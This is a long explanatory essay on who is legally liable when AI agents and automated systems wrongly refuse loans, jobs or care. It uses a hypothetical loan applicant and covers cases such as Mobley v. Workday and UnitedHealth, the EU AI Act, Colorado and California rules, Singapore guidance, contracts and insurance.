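In a product liability case, a claimant can argue that a product is defective because the manufacturer made it wrongly, designed it badly or failed to warn users about its dangers. For a design claim, many American courts expect evidence of a reasonable alternative design. Ms Marsh has a good alternative, an agent that flags conflicts between documents.

Her difficulty is that courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and this branch of law mostly covers injury and damage to property. Losing a loan is neither. A patient whom a triage agent wrongly sent home would have a stronger claim. (The EU's revised rules expressly include software.)

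A claim against the model developer would be harder still. The developer could reply that its model followed the software company's instruction correctly, so any defect lay in the finished agent. If the model had missed the conflict, Ms Marsh would need to show that a better design was available, though any language model will make some errors. PYMNTS, reporting an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, notes that Florida's attorney general has used a product liability theory against OpenAI. That lawsuit does not concern lending, but it could help establish whether a model developer can be liable on that theory.

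### A promise that doctors would decide

A claim for breach of contract can avoid many of these technical questions. In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, an American insurer that runs private plans within the public Medicare system. According to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, they say the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays, overriding doctors and leaving families to pay.

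In 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but it let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. To show a breach, the families therefore have to prove that nH Predict took the place of those people, but not that it was inaccurate or badly designed.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies this. It says nH Predict is a tool to support care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. During discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about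 how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how managers evaluated and paid care coordinators. The families didn't get the source code, because the court wasn't persuaded that it was relevant to a claim about a broken promise.

The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using the program. The timing is suspicious, but a company can change its policies and software at the same time, so the families also want documents from before 2019. The case hasn't reached a verdict. In September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

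nH Predict is a predictive program, and nothing in these rulings describes it as an LLM agent. The contract argument would apply equally well to one. If Ms Marsh's bank had promised that an underwriter would assess every application, she could argue that a four-minute look at a memo wasn't an assessment. A court would then have to decide how much work a human reviewer must do to count as the decision-maker, which the UnitedHealth case may help to settle.

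### A wrong entry in a credit file

Ms Marsh could also sue the owner of the credit database. American law requires credit reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a product that compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other suspects. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report wrongly flagged him as a possible match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

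The court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had a false alert in a file that nobody outside the company had seen, which the majority didn't consider a concrete harm. Ms Marsh would meet this requirement because the bank's agent had fetched her file. She would still have to show that the database owner's procedures were unreasonable. The owner could reply that it had reasonably relied on the lender's reports, at least until she disputed the entry.

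TransUnion's product was simple name-matching software, with no language model or agent. But the case shows that a claimant can hold a data supplier liable without a contract with it, if a statute gives them the right to sue.

### Discrimination without intent

None of these claims depends on Ms Marsh's race, sex or age. If outdated credit files mostly harm one ethnic group, she might also have a discrimination claim. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, intentionally treating people differently, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. To prove disparate impact, a claimant must show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. The defendant can then try to justify the practice, for instance as necessary to its business.

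In the earlier bank example, 2,000 minority applicants received 15 of the 20 wrongful refusals. That gap is large, but the 15 refusals lower the group's approval rate by only 0.75 percentage points, which might not look significant in the bank's overall figures. Ms Marsh's claim could therefore fail if the court compares approval rates but succeed if it compares wrongful refusals. Either way, she would have to get the figures from the bank.

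### Mobley v. Workday

The leading lawsuit about algorithmic discrimination concerns hiring. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use software from Workday, and says he was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

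The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an "employment agency", as Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* explains. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that this could make the company liable. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional role to Workday by having it reject candidates or move them forward. For the idea of delegation, Lin relied on a 1984 appeal court decision about an employer's agents, which Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII* quotes.

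Workday argued that it only supplied a tool that applied employers' criteria. Lin agreed that the maker of a spreadsheet or an email program isn't an agent, but thought Workday's alleged role was different because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She also noted that Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which suggested automation. The law firm Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) objects that an employer's simple filter for minimum qualifications could have produced the same rejection.

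Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and its customers don't know. If the vendor couldn't count as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The vendor is clearly at fault in this example, so what philosophers might call a responsibility gap would come from a narrow reading of the law. Lin avoided that gap by reading the law broadly.

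Lin treated Workday as the agent because of the work its tool does. Some summaries, including PYMNTS's, instead describe the tool as the agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of specific facts. She did not find that the software discriminated, because at this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The standard of proof was low, and the order's immediate effect was to let lawyers notify these applicants. Workday said its software didn't recommend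 anyone, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

The collective excludes people whom the software screened only by criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday would be no more liable for screening them than a spreadsheet maker. In Ms Marsh's case, the bank chose the 40% debt limit, and the software company chose to prefer the credit file. If a court extended Lin's reasoning to lending, the company could be liable for preferring the credit file without being liable for the debt limit.

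Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026, she also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, including for people who lived and applied for work outside California. Workday had allegedly designed and run the software from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own part in screening. Applicants therefore don't first have to prove that each of hundreds of employers broke the law, which would be a huge task.

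The same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says the software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. Lin rejected two other claims without deciding whether the software was biased. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff hadn't obtained permission to add it, and she struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

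Workday denies the allegations. It said in a statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools consider only job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, and that it tests them to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings concern software that scores, matches and sorts applications, not an LLM agent that chooses its own steps.

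### Evidence scattered along the chain

The plaintiffs asked to see the bias tests that Workday mentions. A magistrate judge refused in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which made the tests confidential. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing for this reason. This is sensible for a potential defendant, but if companies do it, the people a tool rejects will often be unable to see the best evidence about its fairness. A company can also mention such tests publicly, as Workday did in a fact sheet, without having to disclose the results.

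The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. The judge ruled that Workday didn't legally control the data, although it hosts them, because it had no right to obtain them on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate. For an applicant, the problem of many hands here is partly that different companies hold the records and each refers the applicant to someone else.

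Individual stories of rejection prove little about discrimination without data on groups of applicants. More than 356 million applications went through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made over 27 million offers, or about one per 13 applications, according to plaintiffs' figures that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. An applicant with an independent 2% chance at each of 100 jobs would have about a 13% chance of getting none of them. Mobley's rejections could therefore reflect discrimination, a poor match with the jobs, or bad luck.

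In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action, which would include members automatically unless they opted out of any claim for damages. Workday opposed this in November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data don't include it. It also argues that a court would have to examine each job, because customers turn on and configure the features separately.

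Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature could halve an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 4% while raising the rejection rate only from 92% to 96%. The two groups of employers would still look much alike to the applicant. Testing for the difference requires applicants' ages and scores, and in 2025 Lin suggested estimating ages from graduation dates. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

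### How far along the chain courts have reached

| Party | Furthest point in these cases | Software involved |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay; contract claims against UnitedHealth continue | Website chatbot; predictive program |
| Application developer | Claims against Workday continue, on the theory that it is the employers' agent | Scoring and matching tools |
| Tool provider | The Supreme Court allowed damages for people whose inaccurate reports TransUnion had sent out | Name matching |
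| Human reviewer | None of these cases targets an individual reviewer | – |
| Model developer | Largely untested in lending, hiring and healthcare decisions | – |

One ruling does involve an LLM agent, though it concerns shopping. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked an agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged in to people's Amazon accounts and bought things for them. PYMNTS reports that the users' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. The case then went to an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a loan agent might need permission from both Ms Marsh and her other bank before logging in to read her statements.

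Lin's reasoning may not extend to model developers. A bank delegates part of its lending work to the company that builds its loan agent, but the model developer may not know that anyone is using its model for loans. The developer therefore looks more like a spreadsheet maker. Unlike a spreadsheet, however, a model can recommend refusing an applicant, and a developer that marketed its model specifically for assessing borrowers would be in much the same position as Workday.

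*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner who can answer for them. A freely copied open-weight model is like a fox, with no clear owner, and its creator would be liable only for something like deliberate malice or extreme carelessness. A high-risk system under a company's control is more like a pit bull, whose owner must answer for it. A loan agent seems to belong in the second category, but the comparison assumes that each animal has one owner. The bank, the software company and the model developer each control a different part of the agent, and a court would still have to decide how much each of them owes Ms Marsh.

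## How laws, official guidance and contracts divide the duties

Courts divide responsibility case by case, after harm has occurred. Legislatures and regulators can act earlier by telling each company in the chain what to check, record and explain before anyone sends a refusal letter. Contracts then shift much of the cost from one company to another.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, assigns duties in advance and in detail. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which for Ms Marsh's loan agent is the software company. The bank, which uses the agent, is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits and triaging emergency patients.

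A provider of a high-risk system has to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them for as long as the system is in use. The provider also has to check the training and test data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and make the system log events automatically. The design must let a person understand the output, override it and stop the system. Before selling the system, the provider has to confirm that the system meets all these requirements. For credit systems, the provider does this check without an outside examiner.

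The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. A bank that evaluates borrowers also has to write an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, which most private employers don't have to do.

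These duties don't fit the outdated entry in Ms Marsh's credit file well. The provider's data-quality rules cover the data used to train and test a system, while a credit file is input that the agent fetches later. The deployer is responsible for the relevance of input data only to the extent that it controls those data, and the bank doesn't control the credit database. The duty to manage risks fits better, because the software company could have foreseen that credit files go out of date. But that duty concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the company might argue that an ordinary mistake about a car loan poses no such risk.

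### When the bank becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies the system substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A bank that told a general office assistant to assess borrowers would become a provider. TD, which built its own mortgage agent, would be both provider and deployer if it used the agent in the EU. Choosing a setting that the supplier had planned for and tested wouldn't normally count as a substantial modification. The bank's duties may therefore depend on whether the rule about preferring credit files was built in by the software company, chosen from a menu, or typed in by the bank's staff.

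The model developer has separate duties, which have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It must document the model and tell companies that build on it what the model can and can't do. It doesn't have to test the model on loan applications.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. The amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expressly names AI models and makes breaches punishable by a fine. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Such an agreement could give an investigator the model developer's test records, which Ms Marsh would otherwise struggle to get.

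A customer that turns a finished general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on a provider's duties. The company that sold the system normally has to help by handing over documentation, disclosing known ways in which the system fails, and allowing testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. One sentence in the terms can therefore leave a customer such as a bank with a provider's duties and nobody obliged to help it meet them.

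### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of these duties aren't in force yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

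| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If companies start using a system before the new dates, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a loan agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for years after the new dates without these duties. Suppliers often replace the underlying language model, so how long the exemption lasts will often depend on whether that counts as a significant design change.

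The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to measuring bias. A bank can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing its applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use them for detecting bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to companies whose AI systems aren't high-risk, but doesn't require them to check for bias in this way. They may use the data only if synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough, and they have to protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The bank would therefore have to calculate its own error rates instead of sending applicants' ethnicity to the software company.

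Supervision depends on how the work is divided among the companies in the chain. The EU's AI Office will usually supervise both the model and the agent if one company makes both, but not when a financial institution provides the system. In Ms Marsh's case, the Commission would supervise the model developer, while a national financial regulator would supervise the bank's use of the agent. Neither would see the whole chain unless they cooperated.

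Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU would rely mainly on data protection law, which gives people the right to correct inaccurate data and to contest decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

### A patient can claim, a borrower can't

The AI Act regulates companies' conduct but doesn't give people a right to compensation when they are harmed. The revised Product Liability Directive provides that right for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, except open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

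Suppose a triage agent wrongly sends a patient home and her pneumonia gets much worse. She has to prove only that the agent was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, not that anyone was careless. Her claim would be against the agent's manufacturer, not the hospital that used it. She could also claim against the model developer if its model was a defective component. Where several companies are liable, she can collect the full amount from any one of them.

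The Directive makes her case easier to prove. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, she needs to show only that the agent was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

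Postponing the AI Act weakens the presumption about safety rules, because a company can't break requirements that don't apply yet. A manufacturer might also argue that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to sustain if the manufacturer already knew the agent's error rate.

None of this would help Ms Marsh, because the Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. Its recitals state that purely economic loss and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, and a wrongly refused loan causes at most these two kinds of harm.

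The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her. It aimed to make ordinary negligence claims easier for any kind of loss that national law lets people recover. It would have let courts order a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's output or its failure to produce one.

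Disclosure would have helped Ms Marsh most, because it could have revealed the instruction about credit files. The presumption would have mattered more if the model had missed the conflict for no apparent reason. She would still have had to prove fault, and the usual limits on claims for purely financial loss would have applied. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

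### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops this duty, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that it also drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments. The state now relies mostly on information and on remedies for people who receive a bad decision.

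The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in which automated technology "materially influences" the outcome, including decisions about loans, jobs, housing and public benefits. The developer must tell the deployer what the system is for, where it is unreliable, what kinds of data it was trained on, and how to review its output. It must also announce updates that are likely to change the results. The deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to explain the system's role and the person's rights.

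A refused applicant can then have factual errors corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. An officer who spent four minutes on a one-page memo wouldn't meet this standard. But the bank has to offer this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

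Colorado's attorney general has to write detailed rules by the same date. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one question raised in the rulemaking was how to divide duties when a deployer relies on a supplier's tool. Under a draft from October 2026, a system's output would count as having influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome agreed with it. The company could still show otherwise, for instance through an independent review of the evidence.

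Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who independently reached the machine's conclusion would appear to have been swayed by it. That is true, but somebody has to prove what influenced the officer, and the bank has the records. Influence is also a sensible starting assumption, given the experiments in which people followed biased recommendations.

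The draft would also require deployers to name their data sources and would presume that they know where their suppliers get data. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and asks for broad categories instead. But an applicant told only that the data came from "a consumer reporting agency" can't correct an entry there without knowing which agency it was. This matters less for loans, because federal law already requires lenders to name the agency. The presumption about suppliers is harder to defend, because a small bank may have no way to find out what its supplier's supplier uses. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

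The law leaves large gaps. Hospitals and health insurers covered by federal health privacy law owe patients little more than a general notice for most care decisions. A model developer isn't a "developer" under the act if someone builds its model into a loan agent without its actual knowledge. The act also excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a person. If the software company deleted the recommendation from Ms Marsh's memo but left the 44% figure beside the 40% limit, it could argue that the agent now only summarises or organises information, even though the officer would probably still refuse her.

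Only the attorney general can enforce the new notices and rights, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Enforcement may also start late because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request to block it, which is due within 28 days of the final rules. The National Law Review notes that the new law removed the duties at the centre of the lawsuit, so xAI may have much less to challenge.

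### California and the rejected job applicant

California regulates automated hiring through two separate bodies of law. One is its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, which confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers decisions made with automated systems. They define an employer's "agent" to include a company that screens applicants on the employer's behalf. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. The regulations don't require bias testing, but employers have a reason to do it because evidence of testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case. A company that relies on a test in its defence generally can't keep the results secret.

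California privacy regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027 add notices and rights. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. The California regulations apply only to businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when the technology replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law still covers a system with a human reviewer if the system's output affects the result.

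Applicants covered by the California rules can find out how the system processed their information. They can often also opt out beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards. But an employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules nominally cover lending, but the underlying privacy act exempts information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules would probably do little for someone a bank refused.

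American state laws on the largest AI models place duties on the models' developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer could comply fully without learning anything about how banks use its model.

### Guidance from Singapore

Singapore's IMDA wrote its January 2026 framework specifically for agents. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. A bank following the framework would decide whether the agent can send letters, name the manager who approved that choice, use software to block everything else, and teach loan officers where the agent tends to fail.

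Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they buy from others, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects, because a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. Anna Collard, an executive at the security company KnowBe4, says in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that investigators will ask why an agent had access it didn't need, and that an innocent-sounding "misconfiguration" could become evidence that the company broke its duty of care.

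Banks in Singapore have a stronger reason to act. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises them, issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but it can lower MAS's assessment of how well a bank manages its risks.

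MAS also worked with banks and technology companies on a proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which they published in July 2026. Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person, and what to record about consequential decisions. A bank could follow it by requiring a person to approve every refusal. SAFR covers the period while the agent is running, which both the AI Act's advance checks and Colorado's later remedies can miss.

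### Ms Marsh in Dublin and in Denver

Suppose Ms Marsh applies to a bank in Dublin in 2028, under the AI Act, or to one in Denver in 2027, under Colorado's law. In both cases, the same outdated credit file leads to the same refusal. In the Dublin case, the software company's agent reaches the EU market after the new rules start to apply.

| Party | Dublin | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model; agrees in writing how it will help the software company | Probably nothing, if it didn't know about the loan agent |
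| Software company | Manages risks, tests, builds in logs and oversight, and certifies the agent itself | Describes the agent's uses and limits; announces important updates |
| Credit database | May need a written agreement with the software company | No new duty; federal credit-reporting law applies |
| Bank, before the refusal | Assesses effects on rights, trains reviewers, monitors results | Gives notice that it uses the technology |
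| Bank, after the refusal | Explains the agent's role and the main elements of the decision if she asks | Explains the agent's role within 30 days; offers correction and, where reasonable, human review |
| Minimum storage | Six months for logs | Three years for records that show compliance |

In Dublin, the best chance of avoiding the mistake comes before she applies. A software company that tested its agent on conflicting documents would probably notice what the instruction did, and a bank that monitored its refusals might too. But the company certifies its own work and may never think of that test. If the error isn't caught, the AI Act entitles her to an explanation and lets her complain to a regulator, but it doesn't specifically require the bank to reconsider its decision.

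In Denver, nobody is required to look for the error in advance, but she has a more direct remedy. A reviewer who looked at the primary evidence would see her bank statements and the credit file side by side. The remedy could come too late to save the house, because the bank has 30 days just to send its explanation.

The difference is larger for people who don't complain. Suppose each bank wrongly refuses 60 applicants a year, and one in ten of them asks for a review. Even perfect reviews would correct only six refusals. A test that led the software company to fix half the errors would prevent 30, including refusals of people who would never have suspected a mistake. But Colorado's reviews can correct one-off errors that no advance test would find. Neither law gives Ms Marsh a new right to damages.

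### What contracts and insurance move

A law may make the bank answer to Ms Marsh, but the bank's contract with its software supplier can determine who finally pays. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous year. If the bank paid $150,000 for its agent that year and owes 60 applicants $5,000 each, it can recover at most $150,000 of the $300,000, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages, can shift the whole bill to either the bank or the supplier. A large bank may get an indemnity from a small supplier, while a community bank may have to give one to its supplier.

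These clauses don't bind Ms Marsh, who signed neither contract, but they affect which company has a reason to prevent the next error. If the software company has capped its losses, it saves little money by adding a check for conflicting documents. Colorado's law therefore voids any clause that makes a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. The law doesn't affect other clauses, so the companies could still use an indemnity to shift the cost of an error like the one in Ms Marsh's case, which had nothing to do with her race or sex.

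Colorado also lets companies insure against discrimination claims. Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it can weaken a company's incentive to take care. Suppose outdated entries cause 20 wrongful refusals a year, costing $100,000 in compensation, and a check that would prevent them costs $40,000. An uninsured bank that had to pay the compensation would install the check. A bank with full cover at a fixed premium would save $40,000 by not installing it. The incentive returns if the insurer charges at least $40,000 less to banks that install the check.

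To offer that discount, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail, and nobody has a reliable count. Some insurers have avoided the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A bank may therefore discover after a claim that its ordinary policy doesn't cover losses caused by the agent.

### Strict liability, safe harbours and shared liability

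Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. One proposal for filling such gaps is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended this for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other serious losses.

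The case for strict liability is clearest when prevention costs more than the harm it would prevent. If the check for outdated entries cost $160,000 instead of $40,000, leaving it out wouldn't be careless under Learned Hand's formula, and 20 applicants would bear the $100,000 loss. Under strict liability the bank would pay them. It still wouldn't install the check, but it would have a reason to look for a cheaper solution that no court had thought of. It would also have to count these losses when deciding whether the agent was worth using.

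A common objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. It could also distort lending, because a bank that pays for wrongful refusals but not for wrongful approvals might approve people who can't repay, or avoid inviting applications from people with complicated finances. The objection is stronger for model developers, because they can't inspect or price millions of different uses. A developer that had to pay for every wrong refusal might prohibit lending uses in its terms. Strict liability seems to fit the bank and the software company better, since they chose this use and profit from it.

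A safe harbour protects companies that meet a standard. Pillsbury describes a 2025 version of California's SB 813 that would let private organisations certify AI developers and would give certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. According to Senator McNerney's office, the law that California's governor signed in 2026 creates a voluntary system of independent assessments.

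Certification could reward companies that test their products, and it would show small firms what the law requires. But a company that pays for its own certificate can look for a lenient certifier, and someone can still give a certified model a careless instruction about credit files. A court could treat a certificate as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, so an applicant could still win by showing that nobody had tested the part that failed.

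When several parties share liability, the rules determine who bears the loss if one of them can't pay. Suppose Ms Marsh loses $30,000, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the software company, 30% to the bank and 10% to the database owner. If each owes only its own share and the software company is bankrupt, she gets $12,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $30,000 from the bank, which would then have to pursue the others. In discrimination cases, Colorado's law allocates fault between developers and deployers and creates no new joint liability. By contrast, the EU's product rules let an injured person collect everything from one company.

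Joint liability can be unfair to the bank, which would pay $30,000 when its fault accounts for only $9,000. But the bank chose its supplier and could have required it to carry insurance, while Ms Marsh had no say in whom either company worked with. Joint liability also spares her from proving each company's exact share of the fault, which would be difficult because even the best tools often can't identify the step where a run went wrong. A community bank with little bargaining power has a stronger objection, since its contract may cap what it can recover from the software company below that company's $18,000 share, even when the company can pay. Legislators could address this by voiding such caps when the supplier's own fault caused the loss.
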